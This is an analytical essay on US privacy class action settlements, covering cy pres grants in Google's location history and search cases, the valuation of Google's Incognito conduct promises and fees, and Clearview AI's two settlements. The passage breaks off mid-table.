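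The plaintiffs in the largest of these cases, *In re Google Location History Litigation*, alleged that Google kept storing the movements of people who had switched off a phone setting called Location History. The class had about 247.7 million members, three-quarters of the US population. Google agreed to pay $62 million, and Judge Davila of the Northern District of California approved the settlement in 2024. He awarded the lawyers $18.6 million (30 per cent) and allocated $42.6 million to 21 organisations. The largest grants were $6 million each to a project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and to the Rose Foundation, and $5.8 million to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Google also promised that for at least three years it would explain its settings better and automatically delete new users' location data after 18 months at most.

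Three objectors appealed, again with Frank as their lawyer. On 26 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. Judge Richard Clifton wrote for the majority that Davila had rightly considered every class member, not just the few who object or might file a claim. Frank told the Daily Journal (*Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal*, 2026) that there was "no question" he would ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The usual 90-day deadline was 24 November, although an extension or a request for rehearing would push it back. No petition had been reported by early December.

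| Settlement | Fund | Per class member | Lawyers' fee | Paid to users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Beacon | $9.5m | $2.64 | $2.3m | Nothing | Upheld 2012 |
| Google search terms, first deal | $8.5m | 7 cents | about $2.1m | Nothing | Set aside 2019 |
| Google search terms, second deal | $23m | 12 cents | $5.75m | About $7.70 per claimant | Approved 2023 |
| Google Street View | $13m | 22 cents | about a quarter | Nothing | Upheld 2021 |
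| Google location history | $62m | 25 cents | $18.6m | Nothing | Upheld 2026 |

### Who chose the recipients

A grant to a lawyer's old university or favourite cause brings the lawyer goodwill and perhaps future work. The class pays for this benefit, but it isn't counted in the lawyer's fee. The evidence for this objection is strongest in the two oldest deals. Facebook helped run the charity that received its money, and nearly half of Google's first search settlement went to class counsel's own universities.

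The location history case is harder to judge. In its summary *In re Google Location History Litigation*, Frank's organisation, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, complains that many recipients had existing relationships with class counsel or with Google. In court the objectors named six universities that lawyers on either side had attended, along with the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, for which some of the lawyers had worked as co-counsel or without pay. Those organisations receive about $20.3 million of the $42.6 million, or 48 per cent, close to the proportion in the search case.

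Some of these ties are closer than others. The six universities account for only $7 million, and large law firms on both sides of a national case will always employ graduates of Harvard and Yale. Co-counsel is a closer relationship, and two-thirds of the disputed money goes to groups with that kind of tie. However, every recipient submitted a proposal, must report on its spending every six months, and may use the money only for privacy work. Davila also changed some of the proposed amounts at the hearing. These checks make a plain giveaway unlikely, but they came after the lawyers had drawn up the list.

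### What the company really pays

The best argument for cy pres is Gilles and Friedman's point about deterrence, since Google pays $62 million whether the money goes to users or to universities.

A settlement that pays charities costs a company the full amount only if the company would not have given the money anyway. Suppose a company gives $2 million a year to a research centre, and a settlement then sends the centre $2 million. If the company skips its own gift that year, the settlement has cost it nothing. The company also earns some gratitude from the centre, which it would not get by paying users, such as the 247.7 million in the location history case. Google already funded some of the recipients in that case. It promised that the settlement money would come on top of its ordinary giving, and Judge Davila relied on that. The promise has some value, but it sets no amount for ordinary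 giving, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a smaller gift in 2028 breaks it. In the search case, the recipients were known to overlap with the groups Google usually funded, and in the Beacon case Facebook could influence how the settlement money was spent.

Even without any such substitution, the deterrence argument supports making the company pay a fixed sum that it cannot get back, whether the money goes to charities or users. In the second search settlement, Google also paid a fixed sum, with none returned, and the money went to users.

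### Whether users could have been paid

Davila's main reason for paying charities in the location history case was that $62 million divided among 247.7 million people is 25 cents each. That would be decisive if everyone were going to collect. Very few people ever do, as the claims data in the previous section showed, and the settlement administrator had estimated what it would cost to pay those who did. Subtracting its figures from the $42.6 million gives these payments:

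| Share of the class that claims | Claimants | Extra cost | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.5 million | $1.9m | about $16.45 |
| 3 per cent | 7.4 million | $4.0m | about $5.20 |
| 7 per cent | 17.3 million | $8.2m | about $2.00 |

At a 1 per cent claims rate, delivering a $16 payment costs about 77 cents. The objection that small payments cost more to deliver than they are worth therefore holds if every class member is paid, but not if only claimants are. The search settlement also makes that objection harder to defend. In October 2023 Judge Davila approved direct payments from a fund worth 12 cents per class member. Seven months later he held that a fund worth 25 cents per class member was too small to distribute. He was applying Ninth Circuit precedent, which considers the average share across the whole class and rejects the test of whether some members could be paid.

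Clifton gave two better answers. First, paying 1.5 per cent of the class, the objectors' own estimate, would be unfair because it would leave the other 98.5 per cent with nothing, whereas privacy work might help everyone a little. Second, Google submitted evidence that it could not identify the class members, because one person may have several accounts and several people may share one. Claimants would have to be taken at their word, so money might go to people outside the class, which would not help the class.

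Forrest replied that people can often remember or look up whether a phone setting was on, whereas nobody could do the same for whether a Street View car had passed. A sworn statement, with the usual audits for fraud, might be enough. The search settlement suggests that this would work in practice, since its claimants also had to identify themselves as past users of a search engine, and Davila called the deal fair. Her argument on fairness is weaker. She argued that nobody would be overpaid because the harm has no fixed price, but a $16 payment for an injury that the class settled at 25 cents per person still rewards claimants for noticing an advertisement.

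Forrest also traced the legal rule back to the Beacon case and found little support for it there. The objectors had conceded that paying users was infeasible, although $6.5 million split among 3.6 million people came to $1.80 each. The judges therefore never had to decide when a payment is too small to distribute, but later courts cite the case as if they had.

### Fees on money the class never sees

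The lawyers' percentage was the same whether the money reached users or not. So under the fee model in the previous section, the lawyers have no financial reason to fight for direct payments, and a charity deal lets them avoid a claims process in which low turnout could embarrass them. In the Street View case, the Ninth Circuit held that judges need not reduce a fee because the settlement money went to charities.

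The record supports this objection in all the charity deals, most clearly in the location history case. The lawyers there received 30 per cent, above the court's 25 per cent benchmark, while the lawyers in the second search settlement, which did pay users, received only the benchmark. Davila quoted the first of Hawkins's warning signs, a class that gets no money while its lawyers are well paid, but found no "subtle signs" of collusion. He pointed to hard-fought, arm's-length negotiations, an experienced mediator and the absence of a clear-sailing clause. The objectors had wrongly alleged that there was such a clause and could not show him one.

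His check on the fee is also open to doubt. He recorded a lodestar of $12,960,632 for 1,794.8 hours of work, or about $7,200 an hour, although the highest rate charged was $1,300. The number of hours is presumably a mistake, but it appears in the ruling that confirmed the fee as reasonable.

There is a fair case for paying the lawyers something. Google's promises about deleting location data may benefit users considerably, and paying the lawyers nothing, as the institute asked, would end suits like this one.

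### Paying for causes that class members oppose

The objectors also said that the settlement forced them to support political causes they rejected. The ACLU and several other recipients campaign on contested issues well beyond privacy. Iowa and 19 other states backed the objectors on appeal in *Brief of Iowa, Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Louisiana, Montana* (2024), and all 20 attorneys general were Republicans. Davila had earlier counted the silence of government officials in the settlement's favour.

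The Ninth Circuit answered, also in the Street View case, that nobody is compelled, because any class member can opt out. Clifton added that no organisation could satisfy all 247.7 million people. Clifton's point is sound, but opting out depends on knowing about the settlement, and only nine people did it. They each kept a claim worth about 25 cents, which no lawyer would take up alone. The rule that grants must go to privacy projects partly answers the complaint, but a group that receives $6 million for one programme can move its own money to another.

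Grants to expert groups may well protect users better than cheques would. A successful campaign against location tracking helps people who never heard of the lawsuit, including future users. EPIC was allotted $1 million in the location history case even though it had condemned the first search settlement as collusive, so the money does not go only to the companies' allies. But the six-monthly reports will show only how the groups spent the money, not whether anyone's privacy improved, and none of the courts asked for evidence from earlier grants.

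### How other courts treat the practice

None of the appeals courts that Davila surveyed bans settlements that pay only charities, but some examine them more closely than others. In a 2019 case about Google's tracking cookies, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, refused to adopt a ban. But it set aside the settlement's approval and told the trial judge to look into the recipients' ties to Google and to class counsel. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, has a similar concern. It advises against recipients whose prior affiliation with a party raises substantial doubt about whether they were chosen on merit. The Ninth Circuit has declined to adopt that test and instead asks whether a grant addresses the aims of the lawsuit, targets the class, and is reasonably certain to benefit its members.

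The Seventh Circuit in Chicago ruled in 2014 that charities may receive only money that cannot feasibly go to the class, and that a judge should measure the lawyers' fee against what class members actually get. The Fifth Circuit in the South held in 2011 that class members had the first claim to unused settlement money. The Second Circuit in New York ruled differently in 2022, upholding a student loan settlement that created a new non-profit to advise borrowers. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2023.

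Frank calls the Ninth Circuit an outlier. Clifton replied that the sceptical judges Forrest cited were giving only their own views, not their courts'. Both are partly right. No appeals court has outlawed paying charities instead of users, but several ask questions that the Ninth Circuit treats as irrelevant. Its rule matters more than the others because most big technology companies are based in its territory.

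Change through the federal rules looks unlikely for now. The committee that drafts them discussed revising the class action rule in 2025, beginning with the requirement that a class action be better than the alternatives, according to the National Law Review's *Advisory Committee on Federal Civil Rules Considering Potential Amendments* (2025). In April 2026 the committee declined to pursue a proposed overhaul, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* (2026). The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments*, published in August 2026, does not propose changes to the class action rule.

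### If AI settlements paid for AI safety

Some of this money already reaches people who study AI. The recipients in the location history settlement include the Data & Society Research Institute, with $2 million, and The Markup, a newsroom known for investigating algorithms, with $3 million. Both grants are for privacy work. The settlement between authors and Anthropic over pirated books has an older kind of cy pres clause, which applies only to leftover money.

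If a developer settled a suit over private chatbot conversations for $50 million, and the class had 100 million people, each would get perhaps 35 cents after fees. The Ninth Circuit's rule would let the lawyers give the money to charities without inviting claims from class members. A grant to test whether chatbots reveal what users tell them would clearly pass the court's test. A grant for research on keeping future AI systems under human control probably would not, because it has little connection to the lawsuit and no class member is reasonably certain to benefit. Cy pres would therefore favour digital rights groups over groups concerned with larger dangers, even if the litigants preferred to fund the larger dangers.

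Finding independent recipients would be harder in AI safety than it was in privacy, because the field is small and many of its research groups depend on AI developers for funding, access to models or staff. A developer could propose a list of respected organisations, all of which it already supports. Groups hoping to be on the next list would also have a reason to criticise the company less. A new foundation with one of the developer's executives on its board, as in the Beacon settlement, would have that conflict of interest built into its governance.

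Still, $35 million could pay for a lot of independent testing, which might help users more than paying them 35 cents each. A judge could lower the risk by inviting claims first, taking open applications for the remaining money, and keeping both sides out of the choice of recipients. Ninth Circuit law does not require these steps. In the Beacon case, the court held that a judge does not have to look for the ideal recipient, because doing so would intrude on the parties' private negotiations.

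## Google's Incognito settlement and the problem of valuing a change in conduct

The amount Google paid in the charity settlements was visible to everyone, but *Brown v. Google*, a class action over private browsing, ended in a 2024 settlement with no fund. Google promised to change how it described private browsing and stored the resulting data, and class counsel told the judge that these changes were worth more than $5 billion.

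### What Incognito mode did and did not hide

Incognito is the private browsing mode of Google's Chrome browser. Chrome keeps no history of an Incognito session on the user's device, which hides the session from other people who use the device, but it did not hide the session from Google. Many websites contain Google code that measures visitors or sells advertising. When a browser loads a page with this code, the code makes it send Google the page's address, the user's IP address and details of the browser. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the complaint alleged that more than 70 per cent of online publishers used Google's measuring tool, and that the tracking continued in private mode although Google told users they could "browse the web privately".

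The plaintiffs sued Google in June 2020 for wiretapping and invasion of privacy. *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024), filed by Boies Schiller Flexner and two other firms representing the class, quotes Google employees who called Incognito "effectively a lie" and a "confusing mess". A judge sanctioned Google twice for concealing its "detection bits", fields in its logs that marked browsing as private.

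In December 2022 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers certified a class to seek a court order about Google's conduct. She refused to certify a damages class because the plaintiffs had not shown that shared questions outweighed individual ones. Class counsel could therefore win changes to Google's conduct for the whole class, but not money. The two sides agreed on terms in December 2023, weeks before trial.

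### The terms, and what Google would have done anyway

| Subject | What Google agreed to do | Duration | Position before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | Tell users on Incognito's opening screen and in the privacy policy that Google collects data in private mode; withdraw two older documents | Google may not reverse the changes | Managers had rejected clearer wording |
| Past data | Delete records older than nine months, or make them less identifying by shortening IP addresses, generalising browser details and cutting web addresses down to the site's name | One clean-up, after court approval | Google kept the records in permanent logs |
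| Third-party cookies | Keep blocking them by default in Incognito | Five years | Google had blocked them since 2020 |
| Detection bits | Delete all four and stop using them to spot private browsing | No end date | Google used them to label private browsing |

The disclosure change probably would not have happened without the suit. Employees had proposed simpler or clearer wording in 2013 and 2019 without success. Schneier's *Class-Action Lawsuit against Google's Incognito Mode* quotes a press report that Google had already updated the opening screen in January 2024, but it had agreed to the terms shortly before. The new wording does not reduce what Google collects, so it helps only people who read it and then browse differently.

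Google's promise to keep blocking third-party cookies in Incognito adds the least. These are small files that a company other than the site being visited places in the browser, often to track people across sites. Google was considering blocking them in Incognito before the lawsuit and began doing so shortly after it was filed. It conceded in the settlement that the lawsuit was a "substantial catalyst", so the suit deserves credit for the timing. But by the time of the settlement, Google had been blocking them for more than three years, and a promise to continue has value only if Google might have stopped.

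Google had little reason to clean up its logs on its own, but the two sides disagree about how much the clean-up matters. A Google spokesman told Carrier Management (2024) that the company was "happy to delete old technical data" that it had never tied to an individual. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier found evidence that Google stored the plaintiffs' data with unique identifiers, but no trial resolved the point. The clean-up also helps people outside the class, because Google agreed to clean up the whole data set after saying it could not pick out private browsing, which made up about 3 per cent of the data.

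### How the promises came to be worth $5 billion

Class counsel put a price on the clean-up using the work of their damages expert, Lasinski. He found that Google had paid members of a research panel at least $3 a month per device for their browsing data, and he estimated the class at 136 million people. The calculation was:

*value = 136 million people × $3 × number of payments per person*

Counsel assumed two payments a year for the seven and a half years from June 2016 to December 2023, which gives $6.12 billion. One payment a year gives $3.06 billion. They called both figures conservative because the panel paid monthly. Changing only the number of payments moves the result a long way:

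| Payments assumed per person | Value of the clean-up |
|---|---|
| Monthly for 7.5 years (90) | $36.7bn |
| Twice a year (15) | $6.12bn |
| Once a year (7.5) | $3.06bn |
| One payment in total | $408m |

A single panel payment is the best match for what Google promised. The panel paid people to let Google watch them month after month, whereas the clean-up removes old data that Google has already had years to use. Counsel described the clean-up as returning the data's value to class members, but also told the court that members could still sue for damages over the collection of the same data. The data's full price therefore cannot fairly be counted as already repaid.

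Counsel valued the cookie blocking at the class's share of the advertising revenue that Google expected to lose, which was $697.4 million up to the end of 2023 and $993.5 million for the next five years. These figures measure the cost to Google, whereas the test Hawkins endorsed in the Bluetooth case measures the benefit to users. They are also correct only if Google would have resumed accepting the cookies at once without the settlement. If the chance of that was one in ten, the five-year promise would be worth about $99 million even by counsel's method.

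The two terms together came to between $4.75 billion and $7.8 billion. Counting only one $3 payment per person and leaving out future cookie blocking, the total is $1.1 billion, mostly from a change Google made in 2020.

### The fee request

The lawyers asked for $217.6 million in fees. A Google representative told Nilsson (2024), in *Class Attys Seek $218M Fee Award In Google 'Incognito' Deal*, that they wanted to "line their own pockets". According to Tech Newsday's *Winners can also lose* (2024), the lawyers based the request on 78,880 hours of work, worth $62 million at their firms' normal rates, and multiplied that sum by 3.5. The fee would be under 5 per cent of the relief if the relief were worth $4.75 billion, and the usual 25 per cent if it were worth $870 million. If the clean-up were valued at one payment per person, the fee would be more than half its value.

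The plaintiffs' lawyers had a case for a large fee. They had spent more than $7 million of their own money over nearly four years, fought a company that hid evidence, and left the size of the fee to the judge. Google was free to contest their request, and the settlement had no class fund from which Google could keep money. But Google's counsel said, in a comment quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, that the plaintiffs had wanted $5 billion "and are receiving zero".

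Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about the full amount at a hearing in August 2024. There was still no final judgment in April 2026, and no fee award has been reported.

She did rule on a similar request in March 2026, in a case about Google's automated auctions for advertising space. Google agreed to offer a control that limits what it shares about a user with bidders. The lawyers valued the deal, which covered more than 169 million users, at between $1.4 billion and $21.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). Power 107's *Judge* reported that the lawyers sought $128 million and that their expert had multiplied a benefit of $36 per user by the number who might switch the control on. Gonzalez Rogers offered to let the lawyers wait and base their request on how many users actually switched it on. They declined, and she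 awarded $21.9 million plus costs, calling the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent".

At $36 per person, the low estimate of $1.4 billion requires about 39 million people, or 23 per cent of the class, to find and use the control. If 1 per cent did, the benefit would be $61 million. Counsel may have declined because they had already waited more than four years to be paid, but nobody was better placed to judge how many people would use the control.

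### What users kept, and what happened when they used it

Members of the Incognito class gave up only their claims to a court order about Google's conduct and could still sue individually for damages. Communications Litigation Today's *Law Firm in Google Privacy Action Files Multiple State Suits* (2024) reported that Boies Schiller had filed more than 180 complaints, which Google called "copycat" suits, in California state court for thousands of people. In April 2026 Google began moving the state cases to federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Google Seeks Relief From 'Incognito Mode' Suits in Federal Court* (2026) counted nearly 50 already moved, nearly 1,900 that might follow, and more than 96,000 plaintiffs. The Daily Journal gave a higher count of 2,296 suits and more than 370,000 plaintiffs, which is still only 0.3 per cent of the estimated class.

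Class counsel had asked the judge to approve the deal without notifying the class, which the rules allow when a class seeks only a court order. Skipping notice saved time and did not directly take away any member's claims, but it also meant members would get no official notice that they had a damages claim to bring before it expired. A group of 185 users with a different law firm sued days after the settlement became public, and in May 2025 a state judge found that some of their claims were too late.

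The same 185 users tried to join the federal case to appeal the refusal to certify a damages class. The five class representatives had given up that appeal in the settlement but kept the right to seek their own damages in arbitration. Other members had not given it up, but in *Brown v. Salcido* the Ninth Circuit held that the 185 had waited too long and that there was probably no way to pursue the appeal without undoing the settlement (Lee, 2026). Lee noted that named plaintiffs generally owe no duties to the rest of a proposed class once a judge has refused to certify it.

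Lee also doubted the motives of the newcomers' lawyers. They could have objected to the settlement as unfair but chose not to, and he observed that lawyers who only object are less likely to earn large fees than those who step in to represent a class. So neither set of lawyers had much financial reason to argue simply that Google should offer the class more.

### A weaker deal that courts accepted, and a case that went to trial

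The Ninth Circuit had already approved a much weaker settlement in *Campbell v. Facebook* (2020). Users alleged that Facebook scanned their private messages for web links and used the links, for example, to raise the "Like" counts of the linked pages. Facebook confirmed that it had stopped the disputed uses and agreed to post a 22-word explanation in its online Help Center for a year. The lawyers received $3.89 million in fees and costs. An objector argued that the relief was worthless, but the court reasoned that class members did not need to receive much because they gave up little. Their claims were weak, and they kept their right to seek damages.

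That ruling ended the Facebook case, and its reasoning makes a settlement like the Incognito one fairly easy to approve. A judge can find the exchange fair without deciding what the conduct terms are worth, and has to value them only when the lawyers ask for a fee based on that value.

*Rodriguez v. Google*, which Boies Schiller also brought in 2020, produced the opposite result, with money but no conduct terms. Google had kept collecting data about the plaintiffs' use of other companies' apps after they switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. This time the judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed a damages class. The plaintiffs asked the jury for $31.15 billion, and in September 2025 it awarded $425.7 million, which Fortune (2025) put at about $4 for each of some 98 million phones.

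The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to stop the collection, have Google delete the data and any models built with it, and appoint an outside monitor. He refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). He reasoned that the violation lay in misleading users, and Google had since changed its wording, apparently at little cost. Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M* reported that in August 2026 he awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million, about a third of the recovery, and called their performance "exemplary". Later that month he rejected Google's second attempt to overturn the verdict, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

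Google had argued before the Incognito trial that a court could order only clearer disclosures, and Seeborg's ruling in Rodriguez suggests that a win at trial might indeed have brought no deletion. The settlement therefore probably got class members more privacy protection than a trial would have, which supports the Incognito lawyers on this point.

The jury's award also casts doubt on counsel's valuation of the clean-up. Paying the jury's rate of about $4.34 per phone to 136 million people would cost roughly $590 million, a fifth of counsel's lower figure. The comparison is rough because the data and the periods differ. But Seeborg read the award as covering the whole value of the taking, including Google's future use of the data, and deleting old records gives back only part of that. The lawyers also requested $70 million more in fees for the Incognito case, which paid the class nothing,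 than they earned for winning the $425.7 million verdict.

### What a judge would need to price a promise

A judge first needs a baseline: what the company would have done without the settlement. Seeborg rejected Lasinski's estimate of Google's profits in the Rodriguez case because it lacked a similar baseline. Lasinski had counted advertising revenue linked to the disputed data without working out how much advertisers would have spent if Google had not had it. The Incognito lawyers had some of the evidence for a baseline because they had forced Google to produce 5.8 million pages, including the rejected proposals for clearer wording and Google's early study of cookie blocking. A judge asked to approve an early settlement usually has no such record and would have to order the company to disclose its plans.

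The judge also needs a way to measure compliance and its effect on users. For a privacy control, the obvious measure is how many people switch it on. For a clean-up, an independent auditor of the kind discussed below in connection with Meta could count the deleted records and test whether the remaining ones still identify anyone. The effect of a new disclosure is harder to measure, but a survey can show whether users understand it. In a survey Google commissioned about Web & App Activity, participants expected that switching the setting off would stop Google from saving their activity. Repeating the survey with the new wording would show whether that wording works. Judges could hold back part of the fee until the results arrive, much as Gonzalez Rogers offered to do.

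Finally, the estimate of a settlement's value should come from an expert whom neither side hires or pays. Lasinski worked for the plaintiffs, and when class counsel sought approval, they noted that Google had not disputed their $5 billion figure. Google had promised to pay whatever fee the judge set, so it had good reason to dispute the value later, but by then the argument was about the lawyers' pay, not whether users were getting enough. Federal rules let judges appoint their own experts, although in civil cases the parties normally share the bill. The Incognito case had a neutral technical specialist, Douglas Brush, who spent a year identifying where Google kept the data, and the clean-up terms rely on his list. A neutral economist could also have tested the $3 assumption, probably for a small fraction of the $217.6 million at stake.

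## Clearview AI: two settlements over the same face-search system

Google's Incognito settlement gave users promises and no money. Clearview AI negotiated one settlement of that kind and one that offered compensation instead, both over the same database of faces. In 2022, it accepted limits on who may search the database to end a suit in which six non-profits had asked for a court order. In 2024, it offered a national class a share of its future value and accepted no new limits. The 2022 settlement is still in force, but an appeals court vacated approval of the 2024 settlement in July 2026.

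### How a photograph becomes a search result

Clearview's software copies photographs from public websites and records where each one came from. For every face, an AI model measures features such as the eyes, nose and mouth and converts them into a facial vector, a list of numbers that is similar across pictures of the same person. A police officer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back the stored photographs with the closest vectors and links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion. The database held about 3 billion images in early 2020, and the National Law Review later reported more than 60 billion.

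Since 2008, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their face geometry. Companies may not sell or otherwise profit from this data, and may share it only in a few situations. The law also includes a private right of action, which lets individuals, as well as the government, sue over violations. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person who wins can recover fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000, or their actual losses if those are greater. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to stop.

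A January 2024 estimate valued Clearview at about $225 million, which 225,000 claims of $1,000 would use up. Illinois has more than 12 million residents. In 2024 the state's legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company collects the same data repeatedly by the same method. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to pending cases, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Even under that limit, Clearview could not have paid $1,000 to every Illinois resident.

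### What six non-profits obtained

The ACLU, its Illinois branch and four local groups sued Clearview AI in Illinois state court in May 2020. They sued on behalf of their members and clients, according to the ACLU's page on the case. One of the groups, Mujeres Latinas en Acción, helps survivors of domestic violence. Its president said in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric* that misuse of biometric data could put survivors' lives at risk. Both sides signed the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* in May 2022, and a judge put its main limits into the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

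| Term | Duration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No access for private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States | Permanent, unless a change in the law allows such access | Access that meets the Illinois law's own conditions, such as written consent |
| No access for Illinois state and local agencies, or for private companies in Illinois | Until May 2027 | Federal agencies, even in Illinois, and other states' agencies |
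| A form that lets Illinois residents block their photographs from search results | No end date | Residents of other states |
| A filter for photographs tagged with an Illinois location | Until May 2027 | Photographs without a location tag |
| Deletion of older facial vectors | Once | Clearview may create them again |

The nationwide ban on private customers matters most. Clearview had already left that market before it signed, so the ban's effect, like that of Google's promise to keep blocking cookies, depends on whether the company would otherwise have gone back. Clearview was probably more tempted than Google, because it was short of money and had once had the retailer Macy's as a customer.

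The deletion term achieved very little. Clearview maintained that it now worked only for government and that the Illinois law exempts such work. The non-profits acknowledged in the agreement that Clearview would rebuild the vectors or already had. The opt-out form does more for residents, although they have to send Clearview a photograph to use it. Clearview also paid $50,000 to advertise the form, less than half a cent per resident.

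Government use continued almost everywhere. The settlement protects a survivor from a former partner who might buy a search, but not from federal agents. Posts by Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt still described the US immigration enforcement agency as a Clearview customer in July 2026. The Illinois exemption limited what the non-profits could demand, but it may be narrower than Clearview assumed. An Illinois appeals court considered how far the exemption reaches in April 2026, in the case summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, Inc* (2026). A government contract does not by itself give a company blanket immunity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Government Contractors, Take Note*. Only the six groups have promised not to sue again over the same practices.

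Only the parties can enforce the settlement. If Clearview ignored a resident's opt-out request, the resident would have to persuade one of the groups to ask the judge to enforce the order.

### A class paid in company value

In the federal class action, the lead lawyers came from the Chicago firm Loevy & Loevy. They and Clearview agreed that the class would have a claim to money equal to a 23 per cent stake in the company, which the January 2024 estimate put at $51.75 million. The stake would shrink along with the founders' shares if new investors bought in. A settlement master, a retired judge appointed to act for the class, would hold the claim until one of four things happened:

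- Clearview sold shares to the public;
- another company bought or merged with it;
- the master sold the claim to a third party;
- the master demanded cash instead, equal to 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the judge's final approval, by 30 September 2027.

The master could inspect Clearview's accounts and question its managers twice a year, but the settlement put no new limits on the business.

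The class's lawyers would take 39.1 per cent of whatever the fund received, or about $20.2 million at the 2024 valuation. The state attorneys general called this share much higher than normal. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois replied that courts in her region routinely allow 30 per cent or more. The fee's timing was better for the class than in many settlements, because the lawyers would be paid only when the class was and could not profit from an inflated estimate.

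Clearview did not know the names of the people in its database, so the settlement administrator notified them through advertisements, which it estimated had reached 70 per cent of American adults. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The class covered most of the country, so fewer than one member in a thousand would collect. Those who did would receive an average of $250 to $485 each at the 2024 valuation, after counsel's fee but before administrative costs. Everyone else who had not opted out would give up their claims without payment.

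### The clients who refused

None of the eight original class representatives was still a client of the lead firm when they rejected this deal. One of the firm's lawyers had resigned in 2022 and taken them with him, and he and the firm then fought over who would run the case. The firm accused him of an "ill-conceived power grab", and he accused it of making false claims about his character, according to Law360.

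Lead counsel blamed the refusals on the representatives' new lawyers, who they said had variously proposed a deal with only conduct terms and the available cash going to legal fees, continuing to litigate until Clearview went bankrupt, or suing its customers. Lead counsel had good reason to portray their rivals badly, but even by their account, some of the objections were about strategy as well as money. They named four new representatives in May 2024 and asked Coleman to approve the settlement the next month. The new representatives could each receive up to $1,500 for serving, and the objectors argued that people who joined after the bargaining could not have influenced it.

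A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed approval, and 24 states and the District backed the appeal, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. California and New York joined the appeal even though their residents stood to receive larger payments than most. Illinois and Virginia did not join. Coleman gave more weight to the 16 individual objections and 1,008 opt-outs than to the states' opposition, and called the individual opposition "remarkably low". Very few people claimed money either, so the low opposition more likely reflects how few understood the notice than how many liked the deal.

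### Why the appeals court accepted a deal with no ban

The objectors who appealed, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, argued that a fair settlement had to address the searches themselves. Judge David Hamilton, writing for the Seventh Circuit, reviewed the claims that might have supported a court order and found each too weak to make one essential to a fair settlement.

He began with the Illinois law, which could not support a nationwide order because only Illinois residents had sued under it. The ACLU settlement already banned most private access, so any further promise would have to add something substantial.

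The national group's main claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview should hand over what it had wrongly gained. The usual remedy is money. Hamilton noted that the objectors could not name one biometric-data class action in which a court had ordered a company to change its conduct for unjust enrichment. He added that differences among state laws would make a nationwide order almost impossible to draft.

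The objectors also pointed to privacy claims under state constitutions and common law, which the complaint had mostly left out but the release would end. Hamilton replied that a release can cover claims missing from the complaint, and that these looked just as speculative.

No court had granted such an order, but judges had few chances to rule because Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled their biometric cases. The lack of precedent is therefore weak evidence about the claims. The argument about differences between states is stronger, because those differences would have been a problem at trial whatever earlier courts had done.

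### Why it accepted payment in equity

The objectors first argued that the class might never receive the money. Hamilton answered that every settlement based on equity carries this risk. In 2002 the same court had upheld a settlement that created a company owned by the class, using assets from the defendant. He expected the settlement master, who would owe the class a duty of care, to demand the cash before the deadline if no better option had emerged.

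They also complained that nobody knew what the stake was worth. Hamilton said its value could go up as well as down, and that it came from hard bargaining. He compared it with earlier settlements, including Facebook's for $650 million. That was more than twelve times the estimated value of the Clearview stake but, as Coleman had noted, less than 1 per cent of Facebook's market value.

The cash option worried him more, because Coleman had never seen the revenue figures. Clearview would need about $304 million of revenue in two and a half years, more than the whole company was thought to be worth, for the 17 per cent option to match the $51.75 million stake. If its revenue were $20 million a year, the option would bring in about $8.6 million, and the class would keep about $5.2 million of it.

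The objectors' last complaint was that class members would profit from the practice they had sued over. Hamilton gave this little weight because the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. In a footnote, he mentioned legal commentator Margaret Schaack's idea of a market where class members could sell their shares to one another. Members with moral qualms could then take cash immediately, although the buyers would still profit from the searches.

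### Amchem and the people with one share

The settlement failed over how to divide the money. Each claimant from Illinois would have received ten shares, each from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Every representative who supported the deal lived in one of those four states.

The governing precedent is *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's decision to throw out a nationwide asbestos settlement. The class combined people already ill with people only exposed. The first group wanted generous payments immediately, and the second needed the money to last in case they fell ill decades later. The named plaintiffs represented the whole class, so nobody had bargained for either group alone. Courts can resolve such a conflict by dividing the class into subclasses, each with its own representatives and lawyers.

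In the Clearview talks, the two sides first fought over how much of the company the class would get. Once they agreed on 23 per cent, every extra dollar for Illinois had to come from someone else. To see how much the ratio matters, suppose there are 100,000 claimants and $31.5 million to share:

| Claimants | Number (assumed) | Each receives at 10 : 5 : 1 | Each receives at 5 : 2.5 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
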